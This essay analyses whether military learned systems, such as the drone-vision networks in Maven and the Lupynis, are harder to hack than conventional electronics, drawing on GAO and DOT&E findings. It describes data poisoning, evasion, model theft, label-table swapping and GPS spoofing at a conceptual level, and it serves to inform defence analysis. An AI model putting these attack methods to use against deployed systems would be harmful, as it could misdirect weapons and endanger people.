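# Cybersecurity of Military AI: Are Learned Systems Harder or Easier to Hack than Conventional Electronics?

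## What a military AI system is made of and what it means to hack one

Most military artificial intelligence (AI) in service today is software that uses a model trained on data to do part of a military task, such as finding a tank in a photograph. A model is a network of simple calculations and its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine the network's output for a given input. A learned system is equipment that contains at least one such model. Conventional military electronics, such as radar altimeters and artillery computers, have no trained component. Circuits and human-written code determine everything they do.

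Writers disagree about whether learned systems are harder or easier to hack than conventional ones. Some argue that ordinary malware (code that an attacker gets a computer to run against its owner's interest) has nothing to attack in a neural network, because training, not a programmer, set the network's parameters. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, take nearly the opposite view. They argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that the model, its data and its specialised software and chips all give attackers new places to start. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI brings no vulnerabilities that are new in kind, only larger consequences when an attack succeeds. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of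 it comes from what each writer counts as the system and as an attack on it, so the definitions have to come first.

### Where armed forces use learned components

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, for target recognition and intelligence analysis. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and radar, and its image-recognition models, trained on millions of labelled pictures, outline possible targets in yellow. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users above 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). This count doesn't show how much those users rely on the learned parts of the system.

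Not all of those people pick targets, since Maven now also supports functions such as logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The software also uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Kunertova expects staff assistants built on language models to draft routine reports, summarise long documents and translate technical material.

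Drone guidance is the use of AI closest to the fighting. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone from the company The Fourth Law. Its onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. In a test flight described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the pilot steered by hand, selected a moving car, and let go of the stick once a red flash on the monitor signalled a lock. The drone then flew itself to the car. Drones that choose their own targets also exist but seem rare. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that a Russian drone with no antenna killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, after its software had apparently picked the final target. It adds that armies have so far used machine vision at scale only to stay locked on a target that an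 operator has already chosen. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* estimates that AI-guided drones are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed, but says reliable numbers are unavailable.

### One drone and one camera frame

Consider a reconnaissance drone, unarmed, with a flight computer that keeps it stable and on course, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link to its operator, a camera, and a small second computer on which a network recognises vehicles. Take away the explosive and the Lupynis is not far from it. When the camera photographs a road, the picture passes through these steps:

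| Step | What happens | What fixes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The sensor turns light into a grid of brightness numbers | Circuits and firmware |
| Preparation | A routine shrinks the grid to the size the network expects and rescales the numbers | Hand-written code |
| Recognition | The runtime combines the numbers with the weights and produces boxes, each with a label ("truck") and a score between 0 and 1 | Learned weights, which hand-written code applies |
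| Filtering | A rule throws away every box with a score below, say, 0.8 | Hand-written code |
| Action | The flight computer circles the spot, and the radio sends picture and position to the operator | Hand-written code and firmware |
| Decision | The operator judges whether the vehicle matters | A person |

Firmware is software stored in a device to start it and control its hardware. The camera, the radio and the flight computer each have their own. The runtime is the ordinary software that loads a model and performs its calculations. On small computers it is often a standard product such as TensorFlow Lite or ONNX Runtime, which civilian developers also use.

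Only one row of the table includes anything learned, and even there a conventional program does the arithmetic. This matters for the malware argument because an intruder can make the drone miss most vehicles by changing the filtering rule from 0.8 to 0.999, without altering any weights. Someone who never touches a computer can also change the numbers that reach the network by repainting a truck. For this reason, Smith and Ingram treat the deployed model as one software component among sensors, storage and other parts. They divide the attack surface (all the points at which an attacker can affect a system) into learned models, data, software infrastructure, runtime environment and hardware.

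A weapon can navigate by camera without using a learned system. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that the Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s already navigated by matching camera images against stored pictures of the ground. Such matching can use a formula written by engineers, with no training. Popular accounts blur this difference. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drone AI as a computer that compares camera images with previously uploaded examples and then adjusts the engines or control surfaces. That description is roughly right for scene matching but simplifies how a neural network works, because the drone carries the network's weights, not the pictures it was trained on.

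### Training and use

A network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. A common form is

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$'s are the inputs (for the first layer of units, the pixel numbers), the $w$'s are weights and $b$ is one more learned number. The $\max$ replaces negative sums with zero. Later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as their inputs.

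Before training, the weights are usually random and the outputs worthless. Engineers collect pictures, label them ("tank", "truck", "nothing") and run them through the network. A formula turns the gap between output and label into a single error figure $L$. The training program then works out how $L$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step $\eta$ in the direction that reduces the error:

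$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The network sets its own parameters in the sense that no person chooses any single weight, but people choose the pictures, the labels, the structure of the network, the error formula and when to stop. An attacker who can influence any of those choices can influence the weights. The pictures are the hardest to protect from tampering. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022) considers a network that identifies enemy armoured vehicles, and observes that such a network needs more images than analysts can check.

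During use, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and each frame passes through the network once. Because a drone's computer is small, engineers often compress the model between training and use, for example by storing each weight as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. Smith and Ingram count this conversion as a separate attack surface. The conversion also changes the model file, so tests done beforehand do not fully cover the version on the drone.

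After that, the army can either freeze the model, so that every drone of the type carries the same weights until the next update, or let the weights keep changing in the field as new data come in. Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University argued for changing them in Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, because the enemy can work out the weaknesses of a model that stays the same and optimise against them. One captured drone with a frozen model does give away the weights of the whole fleet. But letting the model learn in the field gives the enemy another way to attack it. Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can feed misleading inputs to a system that updates itself on what it encounters. This is data poisoning (changing a model's training data in order to change what it learns) carried out while the system is in service. A frozen model is also easier to check, because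 a technician can compare the file with a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version. That check doesn't work on a model that is supposed to change. Frequently replacing a frozen model with one retrained at a base probably secures much of what Shaneman wants at less risk, though footage that the enemy has staged can still get into the training data. The example drone carries a frozen model.

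### What counts as hacking

Hacking can usefully be defined as any deliberate interference with how a system handles information that lets an attacker do one of four things: steal what the system holds, such as a drone's weights or maps; disable it; misdirect it, so that it reports a tank as a lorry or drifts off course; or take control of it. The narrower definition, unauthorised entry into a computer, is less useful because it excludes attacks such as repainting a truck to fool the system, and so makes learned systems look safer than they are. Smith and Ingram see attackers of AI systems moving towards misdirection and partial disablement, by slowing the system down, flooding it with false alarms or degrading its accuracy. An army may mistake such faults for ordinary poor performance.

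This meaning of hacking includes some old tricks. Starck and colleagues compare deceiving an image-recognition model to camouflage, except that the target is a machine's perception rather than a person's. A flare that draws off a heat-seeking missile deceives a conventional weapon in much the same way. Kunertova's phrase "not new in kind" is therefore defensible at this level of generality, but it is little help in judging how much such an attack costs or how often it works.

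A jammer fills a radio or navigation frequency with noise so that the receiver cannot pick out the real signal. This does not count as hacking here, because it alters no code or data, and its effect normally ends when the transmitter stops or the drone leaves its range. Spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, does count, because the drone then acts on information supplied by the attacker. Kunertova notes that the line between cyber and electromagnetic attack is blurring, and spoofing falls near that line.

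Much of the praise for AI drones concerns only their resistance to jamming. The test chief of The Fourth Law told NPR that they are useful because they are hard to jam, which is plausible for a drone that needs no radio in its last 500 metres. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no link to jam. According to Meduza, however, the Nvidia minicomputer on board had no encryption, and Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images stored for navigation and examine code that showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

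### What an attacker can reach

Those experts had physical access because they held the wreckage. An attacker could also get it through theft or an hour alone in a depot. Network access means a foothold in a computer that exchanges files with the drone, such as the laptop that plans its flights or the server that distributes new models. Radio access means being able to send signals to the drone's link or navigation receiver from a distance. A supplier, or somebody inside one, can alter a part before the army receives it. Parts can also come through unofficial sellers. Nvidia does not sell the Zaporizhzhia computer in Russia, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) points to resale markets as the source, where a buyer does not know who has handled the hardware. Finally, an attacker may control only the scene in front of the camera.

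Each kind of attack on a model requires a minimum level of access, which Starck and colleagues set out for their vehicle-recognition network. Poisoning requires influence over the training data. An enemy can get that without breaking into any system, by painting a red star on every vehicle he expects the other side to photograph and leaving the stars off when war comes. Evasion, which means giving the finished model an input it gets wrong, requires at least control of the inputs. Reconstructing the model requires sending inputs and observing outputs. Encrypting the weights does not prevent this, because an enemy could drive different vehicles past the drone and note which of them draw a response.

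Smith and Ingram argue that, "assuming cyber access", breaking into the computer around a model is often more practical than computing an input that fools it. Whether an attacker can get that access depends on the system. Maven has 100,000 users at networked terminals, and any of them might open a malicious attachment. An attacker has no such way into a drone that is in the air without an antenna. The experts whom Kunertova consulted ranked people as the most vulnerable element of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. Their ranking is based on interviews and a workshop, not a record of incidents, and it fits the staff systems better than the drones.

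### Six measures

To say that one system is "easier to hack" than another is to run together several things that need not move in step:

1. Access needed: network, radio, physical, supplier, or the scene alone.
2. Knowledge needed. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's structure and weights (or, for conventional electronics, the code and circuit plans). In a black-box attack he can only try inputs and watch what comes out.
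3. Cost, in money, time and skill, including whether work done on one drone carries over to the rest of the fleet.
4. Control gained, from a nuisance up to making the system do exactly what the attacker wants.
5. Chance of detection, both during the attack and afterwards.
6. Ease of repair: how fast the defender can close the hole, and how sure he can be that it is closed.

They can be applied to two cases from Zaporizhzhia. Reading the recovered minicomputers took physical access and some expertise. Versions of the module start at $249, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, so anyone can buy a similar one to practise on. The reading gave no control over drones already in the air, but it provided knowledge for the next attack. The Russian side might never have learned of it without the press. Encrypting the storage in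 the next batch would be a conventional and well-understood fix.

The same article describes the city's defenders propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off the drones' image recognition. They need only some plastic, access to the scene the drone will see, and a fair guess at what the network looks for. If the trick works, it gives them little control, because a drone may miss the tank but they can't choose where it goes instead. The drone's makers are unlikely to detect the trick, since a drone with no antenna sends no data back. To fix the fault, they would have to learn about the sheeting, gather pictures of propane tanks behind plastic and retrain the network, and they still wouldn't know whether a sheet at another angle would fool the new version.

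## How conventional military electronics are attacked

The example drone's electronics are all conventional except for the network and its weights, and so are nearly all the electronics on a bomber or a warship. The fullest public record of how well such equipment withstands attack is American. It comes mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon official whose office oversees trials of new weapons.

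### Old equipment, many ways in, late security

Armed forces keep weapons for decades. The US Air Force intends to fly the B-52, a 1950s bomber, through the 2050s, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes programmes to give it new engines, cockpit displays and radar. Each refit connects modern software to much older parts. Even a new weapon can be out of date on delivery, because the largest US programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

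Weapons also have more points of entry than the people in charge of them tend to think. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that several programme officials considered their systems safer than other computers because they typically had no direct connection to the internet. But radio and radar receivers take in signals from outside, and USB devices and compact discs can carry malware into a system with no network connection. Some weapons connect to an electrical system that is itself online. Many run commercial or open-source software and inherit its flaws. Ships may run their engines and fire suppression with industrial control systems, the small computers that open valves and regulate machinery. Manufacturers originally designed these for settings where everyone was trusted, and Pentagon officials admitted that programme offices may not know which ones their weapons contain.

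For years the Pentagon protected its office networks and accounting systems but paid little attention to the cybersecurity of its weapons. GAO found that until about 2014, cybersecurity played little part in weapons purchases. The main rulebook for military requirements did not require designers to plan for surviving a cyberattack, and programme offices tried to avoid security tests by arguing that they had been given no security requirement. The auditors concluded that the department probably has a whole generation of weapons whose designers never adequately considered cybersecurity. Adding security afterwards is harder and more expensive than designing it in.

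Military systems take longer to patch (correct their software) than office computers, partly because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could kill people. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but told GAO that fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed systems receive patches only when they return to particular places. Makers of commercial components usually announce their patches publicly, so attackers learn where to look in every system that hasn't yet installed them.

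### One hour to get in, one day to take control

The 2018 review drew on reports of the Pentagon's security tests of selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with officials, including staff of nine major programmes. In these tests, a team plays the attacker against a system late in its development. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that an enemy could use to compromise their missions.

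In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens live and could manipulate the system. A third team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data.

Little of this required special skill. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software whose default passwords had not been changed, so the testers looked them up online. On another system, they guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected to that figure as a measure of security, since a determined enemy has months and would hardly notice the difference between hours and days. One system restricted what each user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read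 the administrator's password and log in with it. In some cases, just scanning a system caused parts of it to shut down, and the testers had to abandon one trial for safety reasons after a scan.

The defenders often did not notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately conspicuous. One intrusion alarm did detect the testers, but it was always red and its operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system regularly crashed on its own. Operators can therefore mistake an attack for ordinary poor performance in conventional systems as well as in learned ones.

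Known flaws in conventional code sometimes go unfixed, which complicates the view that engineers can fix this kind of code. An earlier assessment of one weapon had identified 20 vulnerabilities. A new team found 19 of them still there and used them to take control. Programme officials said that they had a solution but that for some reason it had not been implemented, and they blamed the contractor. On another system, a team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had listed.

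The limits of GAO's evidence could make weapons look either more or less vulnerable than they are. To keep the review unclassified, GAO gave no names and few counts, so readers can't tell how typical the worst anecdotes are. The weapons were still in development, and the flaws may have been fixed before any of them reached a unit. Some programme officials also complained that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. The National Security Agency and the test organisations dismissed that complaint because a real enemy can spend months or years on one target, whereas most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The tests mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate ability. They generally left out industrial control systems and did not cover counterfeit parts, and in at least one case the team was not allowed to test the contractor's own network,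 which the weapon used. The review probably understates what a capable state could do if it had access. It provides much weaker evidence on how easily such a state could get that access, because the testers often started with access that a foreign attacker would first have to gain.

### The record since 2018

The Pentagon did more testing at first. GAO (2021) reported this increase, but also that some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them and only vague ones later. This matters because contractors only have to do what their contracts specify.

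In its annual report for fiscal year 2022, DOT&E wrote that military networks should operate on the assumption that an enemy is already inside them, which years of its own observations supported. It also wrote that it lacked the people and resources to imitate state attackers properly. The following year, DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio had caused critical disruption to missions. Those attacks are more worrying for weapons than stolen passwords are, because a weapon taken off the network can still receive radio signals.

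DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged 6 of the 12 systems it assessed for survivability to be survivable, a higher share than the 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. It rated four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. But survivability also covers threats such as missiles and electromagnetic attack, so these ratings don't measure cybersecurity alone. The improvement could also be due to chance. If each system still had the old 30 percent chance of passing, six or more out of twelve would pass about one time in eight. Some of the tests were also incomplete, as DOT&E reports that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers.

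However, GAO found in July 2026 that fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed their cybersecurity assessments in time for the decisions those assessments are meant to inform. Of 19 programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and urgent equipment, four had completed the recommended assessments on time or planned to. Both B-52 upgrades mentioned above will undergo two key cybersecurity tests after production starts, when flaws are harder to fix.

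The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, has also shrunk. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes a separate GAO review, which found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how deeply and widely DOT&E can oversee weapons. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the number of programmes under DOT&E oversight fell sharply in a single year, though some left the list because they had completed testing or been cancelled. Defense News adds that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a defective system reaching troops undetected.

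It is difficult to tell from public sources whether American weapons have become harder to hack since 2018, because much of the evidence is classified. For the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval reconnaissance drone, DOT&E states publicly only that its initial assessment of how the aircraft would survive cyberattack is in a classified report.

### Three cases

Public accounts of hostile attacks on military electronics are rarer and less detailed than accounts of tests by friendly teams, but a few cases, two of them hostile, give an idea of the range of attacks.

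The simplest attack was to intercept an unencrypted signal, which required no intrusion. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had been recording live video from American Predator drones with a cheap commercial program made for capturing satellite broadcasts. The US military had not encrypted the radio link that carried the video, so the militants needed only a receiver, a laptop and a position within the area the signal covered. They could watch the video and might learn from it whom the Americans were watching, but they could not steer the drone. Receiving a broadcast leaves no trace on the transmitter, and the Americans discovered the interception from recordings on captured computers. Encryption was an obvious fix but a slow one, because every aircraft needed it and every receiver on the ground had to be able to decrypt the video.

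The second case was a test authorized by the US Air Force. At the 2019 DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, the Air Force let a small group of invited researchers take apart the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, a unit that collects video and sensor data on F-15 fighters. The Washington Post reported that they found serious flaws that could have let an attacker shut the station down. The same group had found some of these flaws the previous November, in tests without physical access to the device, and the Air Force had since tried and failed to fix them. The researchers tested the station outside an aircraft, and did not show that an enemy could reach it or get from it to the flight controls.

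The third case was a wartime attack on a commercial network with military customers. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems, and sent ordinary management commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The satellite was unharmed, but many of the modems could not come back online by themselves, and Viasat shipped replacements. Ukraine's armed forces used the service, and so did German wind farms, whose operators lost remote monitoring of thousands of turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union later attributed the attack to Russia.

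Of the three, only the Viasat attackers had remote access and disabled equipment in a real attack. Remote access let a single intrusion reach every modem that the management system could command. A fleet of drones that gets its software from one server has the same weakness, whether the server distributes flight software or model weights.

### Jamming, spoofing and the drone that landed in Iran

Weapons depend on external systems, especially for navigation, and GAO warned that an attack on one of these systems can make a weapon fail its mission even if the weapon itself is not attacked. Satellite navigation is the clearest example.

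A navigation satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The drone's receiver notes when each signal arrives, and the delay multiplied by the speed of light $c$ gives a distance. Because the receiver's cheap clock is off by some unknown amount $b$, each measured distance $\rho_i$ is wrong by the same amount:

$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the position of satellite $i$ and $\mathbf{x}$ is the position of the drone. The drone's three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The receiver can measure only timing, and an error of a millionth of a second in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres.

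Satellite navigation signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are very faint when they arrive. In clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt transmitter ten kilometres from the drone is more than ten thousand times stronger at the receiver. A jammer uses this difference to drown out the satellites with noise. The flight computer then falls back on its motion sensors and estimates the drone's position by adding up accelerations and turns. This estimate drifts further off every minute. The operator usually knows that something is wrong, and the jammer can't choose where the drone goes.

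Spoofing is a subtler attack, in which the attacker transmits imitations of the civilian signals. This is possible because the format of those signals is public and most of them carry no proof of origin. A careful attacker starts with copies that match the real signals, makes them slightly stronger until the receiver follows them, and then gradually shifts their timing. If the example drone is hovering over a road and the counterfeit signals make its computed position drift east, the flight computer corrects by flying west. The operator also receives the wrong coordinates for a truck the drone detects, even if the model labels it correctly with a score of 0.95.

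The spoofer needs only radio access, but he needs more knowledge than the jammer because he must know the drone's position and motion fairly well to take over smoothly. He also gets some control over where it flies. A receiver can detect spoofing by comparing the satellite position with the motion sensors, watching for sudden changes in signal strength, or checking whether all the satellite signals seem to come from the same direction. Military receivers can also use encrypted signals that an outsider cannot generate. The spoofer can still record real signals and rebroadcast them late, but this gives him less freedom than generating his own. A small drone built from civilian parts may have none of these protections.

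In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American RQ-170, a secret reconnaissance drone. Its capture is the most famous possible case of spoofing, which means misleading a receiver with counterfeit navigation signals. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's control link and then fed it false positions, so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. For the Iranian account to be true, the drone must have relied on civilian signals or fallen back on them once jamming blocked the military ones, and outsiders don't know how its receiver behaved. In 2012 a University of Texas team, with official permission, misled a small civilian helicopter drone with counterfeit signals. That experiment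 makes spoofing credible against unprotected receivers but is little evidence that it works against a secret military aircraft.

### What keeps attackers out

Hostile hackers don't seem to switch off missiles and bombers regularly, even though the flaws are so common. This may partly be because governments keep quiet about such attacks when they happen. The rest of the explanation is mostly that attackers have trouble getting access to the systems.

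The first barrier to an attacker is isolation, since weapons mostly sit on closed networks or on none. Olejnik's *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems* accepts that attackers can cross such gaps but argues that they would struggle to keep access reliable enough to prepare an attack and carry it out. That seems right, and it is a bigger obstacle to warfare than to spying. A spy can wait for a stolen file, but an attacker who wants a radar to fail on a particular night needs his code to be working that night. Isolation protects less well against people who can get close to the weapon. In one assessment that GAO reviewed, a weapon kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but failed against authorised insiders and against people who had only physical access, which would include visitors touring a warship.

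Unusual hardware also makes weapons harder to attack. Olejnik quotes a report from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, which credits weapons with few points of access and "atypical technologies". Ordinary malware depends on a particular processor and operating system, so a program written for a Windows office computer will not run on a thirty-year-old radar processor. An attacker has to obtain the device or its documentation, learn how it works and write code specifically for it. This protection depends on few people knowing how the device works, so it disappears once somebody captures an example or steals the plans. It is also weakening as the Pentagon buys commercial components. The example drone's second computer has almost none of this protection, because it runs a standard runtime on a processor that anyone can order.

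Encryption would have stopped the Predator interception, and together with authentication (a check on who sent a message) it prevents strangers from giving commands by radio. Neither helped Viasat's customers, because the malicious commands came from the system that was authorised to send them. Both also fail when the enemy has a device containing the keys. Restricting physical access used to be the strongest protection, since bombers are kept on fenced bases. Small drones lack this protection because some of them will come down on enemy territory in any war.

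These barriers protect a weapon from outsiders, but a supplier who alters a chip before delivery is already inside them. Olejnik cites a US advisory board that mentioned "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks" of this kind on critical weapons, though this wording does not confirm that any attack took place.

Olejnik is less cautious about a 2021 Pentagon briefing, according to which auditors had identified cybersecurity risks in the B-2 bomber, a guided missile, a tactical radio and a missile-warning system. He infers that these weapons have serious weaknesses, including some that would let an enemy take control. The details are classified. Serious flaws are likely, given what GAO found, but the briefing does not show that anyone could take control of a B-2.

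### Programs that find flaws

Skilled labour accounts for most of the expense of attacking unfamiliar electronics. Someone has to read the code, find a mistake in it and turn the mistake into a working attack. Software has been taking over this work for some time. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2016. Machines had to find and patch flaws in code within seconds, which usually took people months. They also looked for the same kinds of flaws in their opponents' systems, so the same search served both attack and defence.

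The contest programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the occasion, in conditions very different from those in a radio with an odd processor and thirty years of undocumented changes. A second DARPA contest, which ended in August 2025, used more realistic software. Teams used systems built around language models to find and repair flaws planted in widely used open-source programs. Weapons contain open-source programs too, and an attacker can study those without ever seeing the weapon. To study secret code, he must first get a copy, which automation cannot do for him. Once he has one, perhaps from a wreck, tools that read unfamiliar machine code will probably reduce the protection that obscure hardware gives, because that protection came largely from the hours of specialist work needed to understand it.

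The owner of a weapon can use the same tools, with the advantage of having the original source code and of starting before the weapon enters service. In development, then, automation ought to favour the defender. For weapons already in service the comparison is less comfortable. The time during which a known flaw stays open is roughly

$$T_{\text{open}} = T_{\text{write}} + T_{\text{test}} + T_{\text{install}}$$

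counted from the moment somebody finds it. AI can reduce the first term from weeks to minutes. It does much less for the second when a full test takes months and involves a real aircraft, and nothing for the third if the ship is at sea. Suppose that writing a patch takes two weeks, testing it three months and reaching the last vehicle six. Making the first step instantaneous shortens the total by about five percent. An attacker has no such queue, since he needs to test his code only well enough for his own purposes, and if it crashes the target he may not mind.

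Finding more flaws also helps little if the owner does not fix the ones already known. The programme that had corrected one flaw in 20 needed a contractor to install the fixes and someone to check that they were installed. An army could instead remove whole classes of flaw in advance. A few projects have done this for flight software using mathematical proofs, but the proofs are laborious and cover only limited parts of a system.

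Cheap drones can be updated faster than bombers. A faulty update to the example drone's flight software won't kill a crew, so the army can test it on a few aircraft for a week and then load it onto the rest in the depot. Shortening $T_{\text{write}}$ therefore helps a lot, because the other two terms are already small.

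## The claim that trained networks resist standard malware

An attack on conventional electronics often ends with a processor running instructions that the attacker supplied. Rob Kraft, an independent software developer, argues in an article on CodeProject, a website for programmers, that planting code in this way "will not work on neural networks", which are "trained, not programmed". The claim is strongest when it rests on four premises:

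1. Weights are numbers, so they contain no instructions for malware to hijack.
2. Nobody understands the weights well enough to alter them to a chosen end.
3. Every trained network is different, so an attack prepared for one will fail on the next.
4. An attacker cannot give a network orders.

If all four held, a weapon that relies on a trained network would be harder to subvert than one that relies on hand-written code. Kraft states only the first two, but the claim also needs the other two to cover a whole army's equipment rather than one device.

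Kraft was not writing about weapons, and he reports no experiments. Security researchers and weapons engineers who defend the claim in print are hard to find. Supporters of military AI don't need the claim to make their case. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, Marks (2020), an electrical engineer at Baylor University, urges the United States to keep developing AI weapons but does not present them as hard to hack. He writes that changing a single pixel can sometimes fool an image-recognition network, and that altering a tank's appearance can mislead software trained only on undisguised tanks. He also argues that complexity makes systems less secure, because the number of situations they can meet may grow exponentially. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 give more than a million.

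### Kraft's five techniques

After ruling out planted code, Kraft lists five other ways to damage a network. He calls a network "closed" if it is frozen and "open" if it keeps learning during use.

| Kraft's name | What the attacker does | What he needs | What he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Replaces the network with one he has trained | Access to the stored model, and knowledge of its inputs and outputs | The behaviour he trained |
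| Lobotomy | Changes the network at random | Access to the stored model | A malfunction he can't choose |
| Paraphasia | Changes the labels attached to the outputs | Access to the surrounding software | Mix-ups of his choice |
| Brainwashing | Feeds false examples to an open network | Control over many inputs and their labels | Errors of his choice, with difficulty |
| Overstimulation | Floods a badly designed open network with unfamiliar inputs | Control over many inputs | A malfunction he can't choose |

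To carry out a transplant, a lobotomy or paraphasia, an attacker usually has to break into the computer that holds the network, and standard malware is a good tool for that. Kraft himself writes that once the hacker is inside the servers, a transplant could be as simple as replacing a file. Malware can replace a file even if no one understands its contents.

Kraft expects paraphasia to succeed most often, and this attack does not change the network's weights. On the example drone, the network's output for a vehicle includes a number, say 3, and a short table in the hand-written code translates 3 into "truck". An intruder who swaps two lines of this table makes the drone report tanks as trucks, with high scores and no sign of an error.

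Brainwashing and overstimulation don't require a break-in, but they work only on open networks. The example drone's frozen model is therefore safe from them in the field. Kraft thinks brainwashing would be very difficult in any case, and most likely to work against a network that learns from a single local source, such as one inside a car or a factory.

He also points out that some networks sit in hardware that nobody can update, which is a real obstacle because the attacker would have to replace the component itself. But engineers can put conventional code into unchangeable memory too, and either way the owner can no longer correct faults.

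Kraft adds that many systems now pass data through several networks in a row, which he thinks makes them harder to hack because the attacker must decide which network to damage. Marks's view of complexity suggests the opposite. Kraft is probably right about an attacker who wants precise control, since later networks may distort the effect of a change to an earlier one. But extra networks help an attacker who only wants the system to fail, because he can cause the failure by damaging any of them.

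### The nuclear argument

Kraft treats the opacity of networks as an obstacle to attackers, whereas *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae 2019), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats it as an obstacle to defenders. The paper concerns the computers and sensors that a state uses to detect and respond to a nuclear attack. These systems can tolerate very little error, because deterrence requires that authorised people can always launch and unauthorised people never can.

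Security engineers usually try to give attackers as few points of contact as possible by removing functions, limiting inputs or disconnecting the system from networks. Avin and Amadae argue that this practice conflicts with the purpose of a machine that acts independently in complicated surroundings, because such a machine needs many functions and inputs. They think the problem is "even harder" for machine learning, because a developer can read a set of rules line by line but can't scrutinise learned behaviour as closely. Attackers can also craft inputs that reliably make a trained model go wrong, and in 2019 researchers had no robust remedy. They recommend that states keep machine learning out of nuclear command and the intelligence systems that support it.

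Officials were already reluctant to put machine learning into core command computers, so Avin and Amadae focus more on peripheral systems, such as communications satellites and simulators for testing strategies. Some of these systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces and get less security scrutiny than purely nuclear ones. An enemy might interfere with a shared satellite, believing it served only conventional forces, and the owner might interpret this as an attack on its nuclear forces.

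The paper offers reasoning but no measurements. Avin and Amadae use "even harder" to compare learned systems with autonomous systems that follow written rules, not with a radar altimeter, so some of the difficulty comes from autonomy rather than learning. They also admit that it is not easy to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. They would still allow machine learning for monitoring conventional systems and staff for signs of attack.

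Being unable to read a trained network's weights hurts its owner more than it hurts an attacker. An attacker needs only one input or alteration that has the effect he wants, and with a copy of the system he can find it by trial and error. The owner needs confidence in how the system will handle every input it might receive.

In 2019 Kramer, who headed the technology and strategy branch of a Pentagon office that counters improvised weapons, told a conference, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform" (Breaking Defense, 2019). He was describing an intention, and his remark is not evidence that attacks on autonomy succeed.

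### Numbers in place of instructions

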